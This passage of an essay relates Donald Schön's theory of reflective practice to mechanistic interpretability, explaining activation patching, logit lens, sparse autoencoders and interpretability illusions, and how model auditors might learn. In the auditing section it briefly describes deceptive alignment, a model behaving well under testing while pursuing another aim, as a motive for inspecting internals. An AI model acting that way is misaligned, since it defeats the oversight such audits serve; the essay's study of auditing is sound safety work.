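# Schön's reflective practice and the hands-on study of AI model internals

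## Schön's theory of skill and how people look inside a language model

Reflective practice is a theory of how skilled people work and learn. The American philosopher Donald Schön set it out in the early 1980s, after studying architects, psychotherapists, engineers, town planners and managers at work. He argued that professionals acquire much of their judgement by acting on a situation, noticing how it responds, and revising their view of it while they are still working. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger subject, is the study of the internal parts of AI models and what those parts contribute to a model's behaviour. It is also hands-on work, in which a researcher reads part of a model's internal state, alters it, and looks at what the model produces. It is an open question whether people who do this repeatedly learn from it as Schön's architects learned from drawing, and gain judgement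 that is reliable but hard to put into words.

A judgement is reliable if it predicts the results of tests nobody has run yet, does better than a stated baseline, and comes with a confidence that matches how often such judgements are right. These criteria are needed because a person can feel sure of a judgement and defend it well but still be wrong.

Suppose an auditor (a person or AI agent who investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour) has to predict, for each of forty components of a model, whether some behaviour will survive if that component is removed. A component can be any internal part that someone thinks drives the behaviour. If the behaviour survives thirty of the forty removals, a person can score 75 percent by always answering "it survives", without looking at the model, so an auditor with the same score has done no better. The auditor's confidence also matters,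 and about nine in ten of the answers given with 90 percent confidence should be right. The definition does not require reasons, so an auditor may pass without being able to explain any of the answers, and fluent explanations do not make up for poor predictions.

### Schön's quarrel with technical rationality

Schön (1930–1997) wrote his doctoral dissertation on John Dewey's theory of inquiry, worked in industrial research and in the US government, and then taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He also played piano and clarinet in jazz and chamber groups, according to *Donald Schon (Schön)*, a profile on the education site infed, and he drew on jazz in his theory.

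Schön begins *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) with a loss of faith in experts. In 1963, the journal *Daedalus* opened a volume on the professions by calling them triumphant everywhere in American life. By 1982, after a disastrous war, the Watergate scandal and expert remedies that made social problems worse, Schön thought no profession would describe itself that way. He traced part of the trouble to a theory of knowledge he called technical rationality, which treats practice as applied science. In this view, researchers discover general principles, practitioners solve problems by applying them, and the practitioner's skill in applying them ranks last, if it counts as knowledge at all.

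Schön objected that practitioners seldom meet a problem in a form that lets them apply a technique. Someone has to decide what the problem is before science can help to solve it. Engineers have techniques for building a road, but deciding which road to build involves a muddle of terrain, money and politics that no technique settles. If the finished road wrecks a neighbourhood, they face that muddle again.

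Schön was just as impatient with people who talk of "art" and "intuition", which he complained they usually do to end the discussion. He wanted to examine the skill, and he claimed it had a rigour only partly like that of controlled experiment. His evidence was a collection of episodes, most of which showed a senior practitioner helping a junior one, and he assumed from the start that competent practitioners usually know more than they can say. This is a reasonable way to describe skill but a weak way to test it, because Schön took his practitioners' competence for granted and did not record how often their judgements proved right.

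Knowing-in-action is Schön's term for the know-how that people use in a skilled performance without thinking beforehand. In an interview, Schön and Bennett's *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (1996), he gave the example of walking, which people do without thinking and don't remember learning.

Reflection-in-action begins when a performance produces a surprise, and it means rethinking one's understanding of a situation while one can still act on it. Jazz musicians who improvise together listen to one another and to themselves, and when somebody plays something unexpected, the others change their own playing without stopping. Schön also quotes baseball pitchers on "finding the groove". A pitcher gets a feel for the ball, tries to repeat what has been working, and has to adjust during the game when it stops working. For Schön, the period of action lasts as long as a person can still make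 a difference to the situation, which might be minutes or months, so a two-week audit of a model would qualify.

In reflection-on-action, a practitioner pauses to think back over what they have done. Schön describes this with a phrase from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, "stop and think". After the pause, a designer may have a new theory of the case, and different aims as well as different means. Over a longer period, a designer may also notice bad habits, such as Schön's example of "falling in love with an initial design idea". Auditors may be prone to the same habit.

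Back-talk is how a situation responds to a practitioner's action, including effects that nobody intended. Both "back-talk" and Schön's "conversation" with materials are metaphors. Schön (1992) reduced designing to a cycle in which the designer sees, moves, receives the back-talk and moves again. For instance, an architect sketches a building onto a slope and discovers that the contours conflict with the building's form. The architect concludes that the site is "screwy" and imposes a geometry on it.

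Schön used a story about Scotch Tape to distinguish back-talk from ordinary feedback. The company 3M first sold the tape for mending torn books, but customers used it to wrap parcels, hang posters and set their hair. Their behaviour was back-talk because it showed that 3M had misunderstood its own product, whereas ordinary feedback would have shown how far the company was from its target. The company went on to build some twenty or thirty businesses on the other uses.

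Practitioners interpret back-talk through their repertoire, the stock of past cases, images and techniques that shapes how they see a new case. An architect sees an unfamiliar slope as a version of slopes they have met before, tries what worked on those, and watches for where the new one differs. Schön considered these trials a kind of experiment, though practitioners judge them by different standards than a laboratory scientist would.

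### Polanyi's stick

The assumption that practitioners know more than they can say has an obvious precursor in the work of Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, another infed article, quotes the line "We can know more than we can tell" from his book *The Tacit Dimension*. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but cannot fully put into words.

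Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained how tacit knowing is possible by distinguishing between knowing something by attending to it and knowing it by relying on it to attend to something else. A blindfolded person who first gropes along with a stick feels it jerking against their hand. As they learn to connect the jerks with the objects that cause them, they begin to feel the far end of the stick knocking against those objects. They still rely on the pressure on their hand but no longer attend to it. Schön used the example of a practised writer with a pen, who attends to the content and ignores the pressure of the fingertips, but would struggle to write with a numb hand.

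People can turn their attention back to the hand, but doing so disrupts the skill. Polanyi held that nobody can rely on a thing and attend to it at the same time. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. Polanyi allowed that taking a skill apart can deepen it if the learner then puts the pieces back together, which he thought happened in practice, under a teacher. Textbooks give medical students the symptoms of each disease, but that knowledge is useless until the students have learned to apply it at the bedside.

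Interpretability researchers might hope to learn their tools the way a person learns to use the stick. A newcomer looking at a display of a model's internal state sees a grid of numbers or words. After hundreds of experiments, the researcher might stop noticing the grid, as the person stops noticing the jerks of the stick, and seem to see directly what the model is doing. But that impression may be wrong, and the researcher has less to check it against. The tip of a stick touches the wall, and a person who misjudges the wall walks into it. Nothing corrects a researcher that promptly when they think they see deception in an activation display.

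Polanyi unintentionally gave a reason to think that knowledge people can't put into words can still be scored. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked which syllables they were, they answered wrongly. The experimenters could still measure the anticipation because they had a record of which syllables were followed by a shock. An auditor's hunches can be scored the same way whenever someone can test them.

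He also remarked that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how they keep their balance and still cycle happily. But someone whose job is to explain how a model works needs the explanation to be right. Getting a model to do something is evidence of skill at getting it to do that, but the explanation of why it worked needs separate evidence.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give a short account of how one produces text. (PatchLens is a browser tool they built to let non-experts run interpretability experiments.)

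A transformer first splits its input into tokens, words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose internals anyone can inspect, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest model in the same family has 126 layers.

Each layer does two things at each token position. Its attention part, which consists of many units called heads working in parallel, brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions. Its other part, a small network of artificial neurons called a multilayer perceptron, works only on the vector at that position. The layer adds the results to the vector it received, so the vector acts as a running state for its position. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Researchers call the activations at one position, from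 the lowest layer to the highest, the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts these scores into probabilities and chooses the next token based on them. The model makes a prediction at every position but uses only the last one to extend the text. To produce another token, it appends the new one and runs again from the start.

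None of these vectors comes with a label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of mechanistic interpretability, that engineers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Early investigators worked largely by eye, going through the neurons of text-processing networks one at a time, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The methods have since become more systematic, but someone still has to choose what to look at and what to change.

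The simplest way to read an activation is the logit lens. It applies the unembedding matrix, which the model itself uses only after the final layer, to an activation from an earlier layer. This produces a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if processing stopped there. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held before they built their tool, a philosophy student gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" ranking high in several of the middle layers. At the final layer, the top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The result is suggestive, but the student admitted to not knowing how to draw firm conclusions from it. The student was right to be cautious, because a later layer may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model depends on may never appear near the top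 of the list.

A sparse autoencoder reads activations in another way. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a very long list. In symbols, an activation h becomes

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each f is a weight. For any one token nearly all the weights are zero. Training trades off two demands, that the sum should come close to h and that few weights should be active. Researchers call each item on the list a feature. Someone, or another language model, then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it, "European landmarks" perhaps. The label is a guess from examples, and the sum always leaves out some of what was in h. Barez and colleagues report that by the middle of 2024 researchers were extracting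 features this way from models with billions of parameters.

Both methods show what an activation contains, but researchers have to intervene to learn what the model uses. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and see what the model does without it. In steering, they change the model's activations from h to h + αv, where v is a vector that pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction and α is the strength of the push. A common way to find v is to take the average activation over texts that show the behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding one from another run and see whether the output changes.

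### One patch in three runs

Lincroft and colleagues work through a patch on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using two landmarks. It takes three runs.

The first run uses the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model predicts "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. The second uses the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model predicts "Rome". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so nothing else in them can explain the different answers. The landmarks also end at the same position, 5, where the first prompt has "Tower" and the second has "um", the last piece of "Colosseum". In the third run, the researcher gives the model the Colosseum prompt again and, at layer 20, replaces the activation at "um" with the saved one from "Tower". The higher layers compute from the replacement, and the model now predicts "Paris".

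Applied to the "Tower" activation at layer 20, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The patch shows that this activation was enough to produce the answer "Paris" in the Colosseum prompt, which nobody could have learned from the ranking alone. Someone who saw only the ranking might have concluded that the model had computed the country but not yet the city, and that could be true.

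Had the output stayed at "Rome", researchers would naturally have inferred that the relevant information was somewhere else. The change in output does not show that the model holds the information only at that spot, or that layer 20 would matter for a different pair of landmarks. To support claims like those, researchers test many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues note that researchers do run single prompts, but mainly to build intuition for later experiments. Schön's theory applies here because it describes intuition that grows out of single cases.

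Lincroft and colleagues also describe a gap between experts and beginners that resembles knowing-in-action. When a patch fails to move the output, an expert learns from the result and revises the set-up, while a beginner cannot tell whether the result is informative or comes from a badly built prompt or a broken tool. Many small details can mislead a beginner. For example, a stray space at the end of a prompt changes the predicted token, and if the prompt stops at the end of a sentence, the model predicts punctuation. Experts, on this account, automatically keep the limits of each result in mind. This is plausible, but Lincroft and colleagues studied novices, and their description of experts rests on background knowledge of the field, not on measurement. Such fluency also would not show that experts' judgement is reliable, since a person may be very good at setting up a clean patch but no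 better than the baseline at predicting which component drives a behaviour.

### Explaining a mechanism and auditing a model

People look inside models for different purposes, and some purposes depend more than others on judgement that nobody can put into words. A researcher who wants to explain a mechanism starts with a known behaviour, such as naming the city where a landmark stands, and tries to give an account of it that others can check. Hunches help the researcher choose the next experiment, but readers of the finished account don't have to trust those hunches.

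An auditor who has to decide whether a model hides something starts without a behaviour to explain, and there may be nothing to find. Time is short, and the model's internals are only one source of evidence alongside ordinary conversation with it. The auditor must still give someone a verdict, which can be right without a full account of any mechanism. The auditor therefore relies more on hunches to decide where to look and when to stop. Outside an auditing game, in which one team trains a behaviour into a model for another team to find, there is usually no known answer to check the verdict against.

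Barez and colleagues say that safety motivates many studies in the field. Tests of behaviour alone may miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other aim. Researchers hope that examining the internals would reveal it, but Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough. Researchers have testable explanations of narrow behaviours, but an auditor would find it much harder to be confident that a model hides nothing.

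In *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation*, Schön (1992) considered whether a program could design the way people do. He thought his account of designing set a formidable standard for such a program, and that it held more promise as a source of ideas for a computer-based design assistant. He did not write about people who examine the inside of a trained program to find out what drives its behaviour, so whether his theory applies to them still has to be tested.

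The closest parallel to interpretability research in Schön's work is a study of MIT students who used a program called Growltiger. A student drew a bridge or a beam on the screen, specified the materials, put a load on it and watched it bend. The program's developer had intended it as a design tool, not a teaching tool, but the students learned from it because the structures behaved in ways they had not expected. Schön quotes one of their questions: "What on earth makes this structure become stiffer as I take material away?" An interpretability researcher might ask a similar question after an ablation. The students already had equations that described the behaviour, but they did not connect them with anything they could see until a surprise made them look. They could check their new understanding against a settled theory of statics. No comparable theory exists for the inside of a language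 model, so a researcher surprised by the result of a patch can only run another experiment.

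## How a surprise during probing changes an auditor's judgement

Skilled people mostly don't think about what they are doing while it goes well. Schön (1983) built a learning cycle on this observation in *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, the second chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*. A practitioner follows a routine until it produces a surprise, welcome or unwelcome. The surprise prompts them to look for the assumption behind the routine, for instance by asking which features of the case they were responding to or how they had framed the problem. They criticise the assumption, describe the situation in a new way, and test that description with an experiment on the spot. If the result is another surprise, they repeat the cycle.

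An ophthalmologist told Schön about a patient who had both glaucoma and uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. The treatment for each disease made the other worse. When the patient arrived, they were already being treated at a level too low to cure either disease but high enough to do harm. The ophthalmologist stopped all treatment and waited to see what would happen. The uveitis remained in a much milder form, but the glaucoma vanished, so the treatment had been causing the glaucoma. Until then, the treatment had rested on the assumption that the patient had two diseases.

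Another of Schön's cases is weaker evidence. An investment banker spent a day at one of the largest banks in Latin America. The figures looked satisfactory, but the banker had a gnawing feeling that something was wrong, traced it to the staff being far more deferential than the banker's standing warranted, and refused any new business. Some months later the bank went bankrupt. However, the banker told the story knowing how it ended, and Schön doesn't say how often similar feelings turned out to be wrong.

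### The children and the blocks

Schön's most detailed example of the cycle comes from *If you want to get ahead, get a theory* (1974), in which the psychologists Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder asked children in Geneva to balance blocks across a narrow metal bar. They first tested 44 children, aged from about four and a half to about nine and a half, and saw 23 of them again about a year later. Some blocks had their weight spread evenly and balanced at the middle. Others were visibly heavier at one end, because they consisted of a block glued to a piece of plywood, and others had metal hidden inside one end. One type would not balance without counterweights. One observer took notes while another taped a running commentary on every correction, hesitation and long pause, because the researchers wanted to infer the children's assumptions from their actions.

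Many of the youngest children put a block on the bar at any point and let go. When it fell, they tried again while pressing down hard. At six or seven, nearly all the children tried every block at its geometric centre first. One explained that "things always balance in the middle". Slightly older children, when asked to add small blocks to one that was already balancing, piled up to ten in a precarious tower over the centre instead of spreading them out. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder called this sort of assumption a theory-in-action, an implicit idea that shows in what a child does.

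The lopsided blocks fell off. Some children kept placing them at the centre, more and more carefully, with very slight corrections to either side. They were puzzled when they failed with blocks they had balanced earlier: "Heh, what's gone wrong with this one, it worked before". Then they gave up and declared the blocks impossible to balance.

Other children, generally aged seven or eight, began to move the blocks off centre, first the visibly lopsided ones and then, "almost reluctantly", the ones whose weights were hidden. They paused often. After a while, they corrected towards the point of balance after a single failure at the centre. In the end they stopped trying the centre first and instead lifted each block, felt which end was heavier, and put it down very close to the right place.

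Schön uses "action-response" for the repeated placing and "theory-response" for the change of theory. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder had defined the terms as two ways of interpreting a result. In an action-response, the child takes the result as success or failure at balancing; in a theory-response, as confirming or contradicting a theory. Their definition is more useful, because one result can be both a success and a contradiction. A block that balances away from its centre satisfies a child who only wants it to stay up, but contradicts the theory of a child who thinks blocks balance at their centre. Twenty-two of the children also built toy railway circuits, and a child who made theory-responses in one task might make action-responses in the other, so the terms don't sort children into two kinds.

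The researchers guessed at each child's theory as they went along and set problems to test the guess, rather than standardising the problems in advance. This method is better for discovering such patterns than for establishing what causes them. Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues (2012), in *Children Balance Theories and Evidence in Exploration, Explanation, and Learning*, ran a more controlled test. They first sorted children by how they tried to balance lopsided blocks. Then they showed each child a lopsided block that was apparently balancing, either at its geometric centre or at its centre of mass, and offered an unfamiliar toy as an alternative. Children who believed that blocks balance at their geometric centre explored the block more when it balanced at its centre of mass. Children who took weight into account explored it more when it balanced at its geometric centre. Both groups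 preferred the new toy when the block did what they expected. Younger children with no theory preferred the toy wherever the block balanced. Whether the same sight surprised a child therefore depended on what the child already believed.

A hidden magnet was holding the block up. The magnet explained the balancing equally well in every case, but children appealed to it selectively, when the block had contradicted their theory. In follow-up experiments, children revised their predictions when there was no magnet to explain the evidence away, and kept their old predictions when there was one.

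### A patch that stops working

A hypothetical probing session shows how the cycle might run for an auditor. The auditor is working with the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts on a model with 80 layers, and copies the activation at the end of "Eiffel Tower" into the matching position in the Colosseum run, one layer at a time. This is routine after a few dozen sessions. The auditor expects the answer to flip from "Rome" to "Paris" at every layer, since only the landmark differs between the prompts. It flips at layers 5, 10, 20 and 30, but at layers 50 and 60 the model still predicts "Rome".

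The routine relied on the assumption, which the auditor may never have put into words, that information about the city stays at the landmark's position in the prompt. But the model makes its prediction at the last word of the prompt, "of", and attention can carry information there from earlier positions. If that has happened by layer 50, changing the landmark's activation is too late to affect the answer. Under the new description, the information starts at the landmark and reaches the end of the prompt somewhere between layers 30 and 50. The auditor can test this by patching the activation at "of", which should leave the answer unchanged at layer 20 and flip it at layer 60, though either prediction could fail. If patching neither position flips the answer at layer 40, the information may be split between them or passing through a word in between.

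An auditor who makes an action-response behaves like the children who kept trying to balance blocks at the centre. The auditor reruns the patch at layer 60, removes a stray space, tries another pair of landmarks, and finally notes that late layers "don't patch cleanly" and leaves them out of the write-up. None of these steps is foolish in itself. A stray space can spoil a patch, and one type of block in Geneva was impossible to balance unaided. The problem is that the auditor still assumes each time that the landmark is the right place to patch.

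An auditor who makes a theory-response may also suspect the code, but checks it. The model computes its answer from the activation at the last position of the last layer, so replacing that activation with the one from the Eiffel Tower run has to produce "Paris". This patch doesn't show where the model stores the city, but if it fails, the code is broken. If it works, the auditor can no longer easily blame the code for the surprise.

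It is easier to learn nothing from a surprise when the result is welcome. Suppose the auditor patches the word "is" by mistake at layer 10 and the answer flips. An auditor who only wanted a flip will move on, but one who believed that information about the city was still at the landmark's position now has evidence against that belief.

Bonawitz and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a contradiction makes people curious. For a hypothesis h and data d,

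p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

Belief in a hypothesis h after seeing the data is proportional to how plausible h was beforehand, multiplied by how probable h made the data. Suppose an auditor gives a 90 percent chance that the information stays at the landmark and a 10 percent chance that it moves, and that a failure at layer 60 has a probability of 0.1 if the information stays and 0.9 if it moves. Both products are 0.09, so seeing the failure takes the auditor from 90 percent confidence to even odds, which is a good reason to run another experiment.

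Suppose the auditor thinks the code is so unreliable that the patch would fail half the time even if the information stayed put. With the other figures unchanged, the products are 0.45 and 0.09, and confidence in the old idea falls only from 90 to about 83 percent. The suspected bug has the same effect as the magnet. The bug may be real, so it's worth taking a minute to check the code before deciding what the failure means.

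### Four predictions about auditors

Schön's theory implies at least four predictions that someone could test on auditors. So far, the evidence for and against them comes from children and from people in other professions.

Judgement should improve with varied cases. Schön thought that practitioners build a repertoire by meeting many variations on a few types of case. To test this, two groups of auditors could run the same number of patches, one on many kinds of prompt and the other on near copies of a single prompt, and then predict results on prompts that neither had seen. Equal scores would count against the claim. The improvement may not be steady, however. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, children too young to have a theory of balance used trial and error to balance lopsided blocks about as well as even ones, while older children who believed that blocks balance at their centre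 could take longer over the lopsided ones. An auditor who has run fifty patches might similarly do worse than a beginner on an odd case, so the test would have to run long enough for performance to recover.

Surprise is probably not necessary for learning. Schön wrote only that "much" reflection-in-action hinges on surprise, and his baseball pitchers study their winning habits when nothing has gone wrong. The psychologist Dixon (2007) describes evidence that people also form new representations by noticing regularities in what they already do successfully. Some of the younger children in Geneva likewise balanced a block one way and then tried other ways of balancing it. It is more plausible that people give up a wrong assumption mainly after it has failed. If auditors wrote down a prediction before every run, a researcher could check whether they change their minds more after wrong predictions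 than after correct ones, and whether those changes improve their later predictions.

Auditors with tacit knowledge should perform better than the rules they can write down. Schön quotes the management writer Chester Barnard on a schoolboy who solves quadratic equations but "could not write the text books which are registered in his mind". He also borrows the architect Christopher Alexander's example of Slovakian peasants who made beautiful shawls for generations. They could recognise a bad shawl and avoid repeating it, but they could not produce good new designs when aniline dyes arrived. The test for auditors is to have them occasionally write down the rule they are using and have a colleague apply it mechanically to new cases. If the auditor predicts better than the rule, the auditor knows something it leaves out, but if the rule does just as well, there is no sign of tacit knowledge.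 Schön also allowed that people sometimes start with an understanding they can state and later absorb it into their feel for the work.

Routine should lead to what Schön calls overlearning, in which practitioners know their usual cases so well that they stop noticing what doesn't fit. They may fall into patterns of error they can't correct, as the younger children did with the blocks. Schön also describes "junk categories" that people use to explain failures away. Technical analysts, for example, blame "personality" or "politics" when their recommendations fail. An auditor's junk category might be "noise". Malinin (2018) points out in *Situated Design-Thinking in Architectural Practice* that specialists also get fewer occasions for the reflection that would correct them. An experimenter could test the effect of routine by slipping a few contradictory results into a long series of ordinary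 ones and into a short series, then counting how many the auditors report. The prediction would fail if they caught as many after the long series as after the short one.

### Objections to Schön

Many of Schön's critics work in teacher and social work training, where students often have to demonstrate that they reflect. Canning (2008), in *Reflecting on the Reflective Practitioner*, complained that Schön never defined "reflection" and, within about a dozen pages, used it to cover thinking about what one is doing, having a "feel for" something, intuitive knowing, and criticising one's own tacit understandings. Ixer (1999), in *There's No Such Thing As Reflection*, doubted that social work courses should assess reflection, because assessors would mark students against their own private ideas of it.

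Munby (1989) and Malinin offer partial replies. Munby suggests that some people who use Schön's work have misinterpreted his two concepts of reflection, and takes "reframing" to be the central idea. Malinin compared Schön's concepts with research on perception and prediction and judged the principles behind them sound, but found that Schön blurred reflection-in-action with knowing-in-action. In Malinin's example, an architect cutting a foam model describes how you stop thinking and just cut until "something is there", and only then think about it. Malinin would reserve "reflection-in-action" for the thinking that comes after the surprise. That makes the term clearer, but fitting cognitive science does not show that anyone's judgements are right.

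An auditor's written prediction can be right or wrong whether or not anyone can define reflection. The vagueness of the term would matter a great deal if someone graded auditors on how well they reflect, but nobody has to do that.

Michael Eraut, a researcher on professional learning, objected that reflection does not fit inside fast action. As Ixer reports the argument, people who turn to examine their own action have already left it, mentally if not physically, so they are reflecting on the action and no longer in it. Ixer adds that Schön never identified time as a significant concept, but this is wrong, because Schön used the term "action-present" for the period during which a practitioner can still affect the outcome. For a lawyer, that period may last seconds in a courtroom exchange and months in an antitrust case. Canning quotes this passage and thinks it adds to the confusion. Canning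 has a point, because a period that can last months includes much of what most people would call thinking back. With this definition, we can at least answer whether it is too late to change anything.

Yanow and Tsoukas (2009), in *What is Reflection-In-Action?*, share some of Eraut's doubts. They note that when Schön illustrates reflection-in-action with a gate he was building, he seems to be sitting back and thinking. They respond by distinguishing surprises by severity, using terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. In a malfunction, your glasses aren't on the coffee table, so you look on the kitchen table and carry on. In a temporary breakdown, they aren't there either, and you start paying attention to how you are searching. In a total breakdown, the work stops and you analyse the problem from outside, as when a driver stops trying to work around a faulty gearbox and takes it apart.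 People can handle a malfunction during fast action without anything Eraut would call reflection, so his objection applies mainly to the worse surprises.

The objection that practitioners have too little time to reflect loses most of its force in a probing session, because the auditor can save the activations and run the same patch on the same prompt the next day. The education scholar Max van Manen, whom Ixer also cites, thought practitioners could reflect only if they could slow down, go back and try again, and make experiments cheaper and less risky. Social workers seldom can, and Ixer complains that Schön drew his theory from people like architects and engineers, who face less pressure to act at once. That complaint is a reason to expect the theory to suit auditors better than social workers.

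The drawback of easy reruns is that an auditor can keep up an action-response for much longer than a child with a falling block, trying hundreds of small variations until one flips the answer. Automation can also hide the surprise. Yanow and Tsoukas distinguish feedback, which someone asked for, from back-talk, which no one did. An auditor's script checks whether "Paris" came out on top. If the model predicts "Athens" at layer 40, that is back-talk, and a script that records only "flipped" or "not flipped" discards it. Yanow and Tsoukas add that events don't come marked as surprising, so a person has to be open enough to register them. Writing down the expected output before each run makes a mismatch harder to overlook.

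Pausing does not answer the criticism that Schön neglected the social setting. Yanow and Tsoukas argue that he treated surprise as a private mental event, even though people learn what counts as good work from others in their practice. In an audit team, colleagues help decide which failed patches are "noise". If the senior members dismiss every failure at the late layers, a newcomer who notices one soon learns not to mention it. Malinin reports a related criticism of Schön's best-known case, in which the architect Quist teaches a student called Petra. Petra sometimes questioned Quist's methods, and Schön ignored those moments. Quist might have learned from them, since an expert who has stopped noticing a misfit may need a beginner to point it out.

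## What a successful intervention proves about a component

In Schön's best-known case, the student Petra showed the architect Quist her drawings for an elementary school. She had begun with six classroom units but found them "too small in scale to do much with". She joined them into L shapes, which put grade one next to two, three next to four and five next to six. She liked the result because the shapes were large enough to design with, the pairing suited her ideas about teaching, and she had gained some usable outdoor space. But it still bothered her that the building would not fit the slope.

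Petra never found out why the L shapes were better. She blamed the size of the old units, but perhaps six separate boxes of any size would have looked scattered, or perhaps an L works because it half encloses a space. Schön accepted that other theories could explain such a result equally well. Petra didn't need to choose between them, because she wanted a better layout and now had one. An auditor who patches a component and gets the output they hoped for also has a result that several theories could explain, but the auditor's job is to find out why the patch worked.

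### Schön's three kinds of experiment

Schön used "experiment" broadly, for any action someone takes to see what it leads to. In an exploratory experiment, the person acts without predicting the result, like a newcomer wandering around a strange neighbourhood. In a move test, they act to bring about a change they want, as when a carpenter fastens a board across a corner to make a frame stable. In a hypothesis test, they try to tell competing explanations apart, and they succeed if the result fits one explanation and conflicts with the others. The carpenter would be testing hypotheses if they tried one device after another to find out what makes the frame stable.

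Moves have side effects, so Schön judged a move by whether the person making it likes its consequences as a whole. A parent who gives a crying child a quarter may quiet the child but also teach them to cry for money. A move can also succeed through a consequence the person didn't intend, as when a chess player delivers checkmate by accident.

An auditor who removes attention heads at random to see what happens is exploring, and one who steers a model to stop it flattering users is testing a move. To test a hypothesis about the flattery, the auditor would have to find an intervention for which two explanations predict different outputs.

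Schön also claimed that one action can serve all three purposes at once. Quist told Petra to stop following the contours and to impose a geometry of parallel lines on the slope, which she could always break open later. By sketching this, he explored how the slope would affect the layout, tried to get Petra unstuck, and tested his hunch that an imposed geometry would work on the site. The sketch showed classrooms stepping down the hill at intervals of up to five feet, with room for nooks between the levels, and Quist liked that and kept going.

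A move also tests the theory behind it, so Schön distinguished four outcomes, depending on whether the result surprises the practitioner and whether the practitioner likes it.

| | The practitioner likes the result | The practitioner dislikes the result |
|---|---|---|
| **No surprise** | The move succeeds and the theory holds up | The move fails but the theory holds up |
| **Surprise** | The move succeeds but the theory fails | The move fails and so does the theory |

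A practitioner who dislikes the result has to try something else, and has to rethink the theory if the result was a surprise. But if they like the result, they may stop there, even if the theory has failed. Schön called this the logic of affirmation, and thought it set the proper limit on how rigorous an experiment in practice needs to be.

Schön described practitioners as wanting to understand a situation mainly so that they can change it, and he put their hypotheses in the imperative mood: "Let it be the case" that this site has a geometry of parallels. The architect Quist then tries to make that true. Trying to make a hypothesis true would be a serious bias in a laboratory, but it is an architect's job, and the design can still fail if he is wrong about the slope.

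The rule doesn't work for auditors because they want to know what a model does when nobody is interfering with it. If Quist's geometry works, Petra's school will have that geometry, but an auditor's patch can make a direction in a model's activations control the output even if that direction doesn't control it without the patch.

Interpretability researchers don't always separate understanding a model from changing it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "or to accomplish other practical goals". A team that has made a model more polite can meet this definition even if it can't predict anything else about the model. Making the model more polite may be all the team needs, provided it also looks for side effects, but it isn't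 enough for an auditor who has to say which component made the model rude.

### A patch along a direction the model never uses

A small calculation shows how misleading a satisfying result can be. Suppose the activation at some point in a model is a pair of numbers (c, d). c is 1 when the input has a certain feature and −1 when it doesn't, but nothing later in the model uses c. d is always 0, and the output of this part of the model equals d, so the output is 0 whether or not the input has the feature.

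An auditor patches from an input with the feature, (1, 0), into an input without it, (−1, 0). Replacing the whole activation gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0, as it should. But researchers often want to patch only one direction, because models seem to store many features as directions that cut across individual neurons. To do this, they measure how far each of the two activations extends along the direction, and then shift the target activation along it by the difference. With the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the steps are:

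- the source activation extends (1, 0) · v = 1/√2 along v
- the target activation extends (−1, 0) · v = −1/√2 along v
- the difference is √2, so the shift is √2 v = (1, 1)
- the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output moves from 0 to 1, but d is never 1 in an ordinary run. The direction v responds to the feature only because it includes c, and affects the output only because it includes d. The patch connects c and d, which the model keeps separate. An auditor who was hoping for a change would still conclude that v carries the feature and that the model uses it.

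Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this effect an interpretability illusion. In their terms, c is causally disconnected and d is dormant. Their toy network also has a working pathway. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output equals x. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 produces the hidden values (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The auditor would want to see this output, but the third value, which normally carries x to the output, hasn't changed.

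### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in two real models. The first, GPT-2 Small, is an early language model that can work out who receives something in a simple story. If Mary and John go shopping and John then gives some milk to somebody, the model fills in "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use the signal to pick the other name. The multilayer perceptron in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found it contributed very little.

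Makelov and colleagues looked there anyway, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. The perceptron has 3,072 hidden neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected and can't affect anything later.

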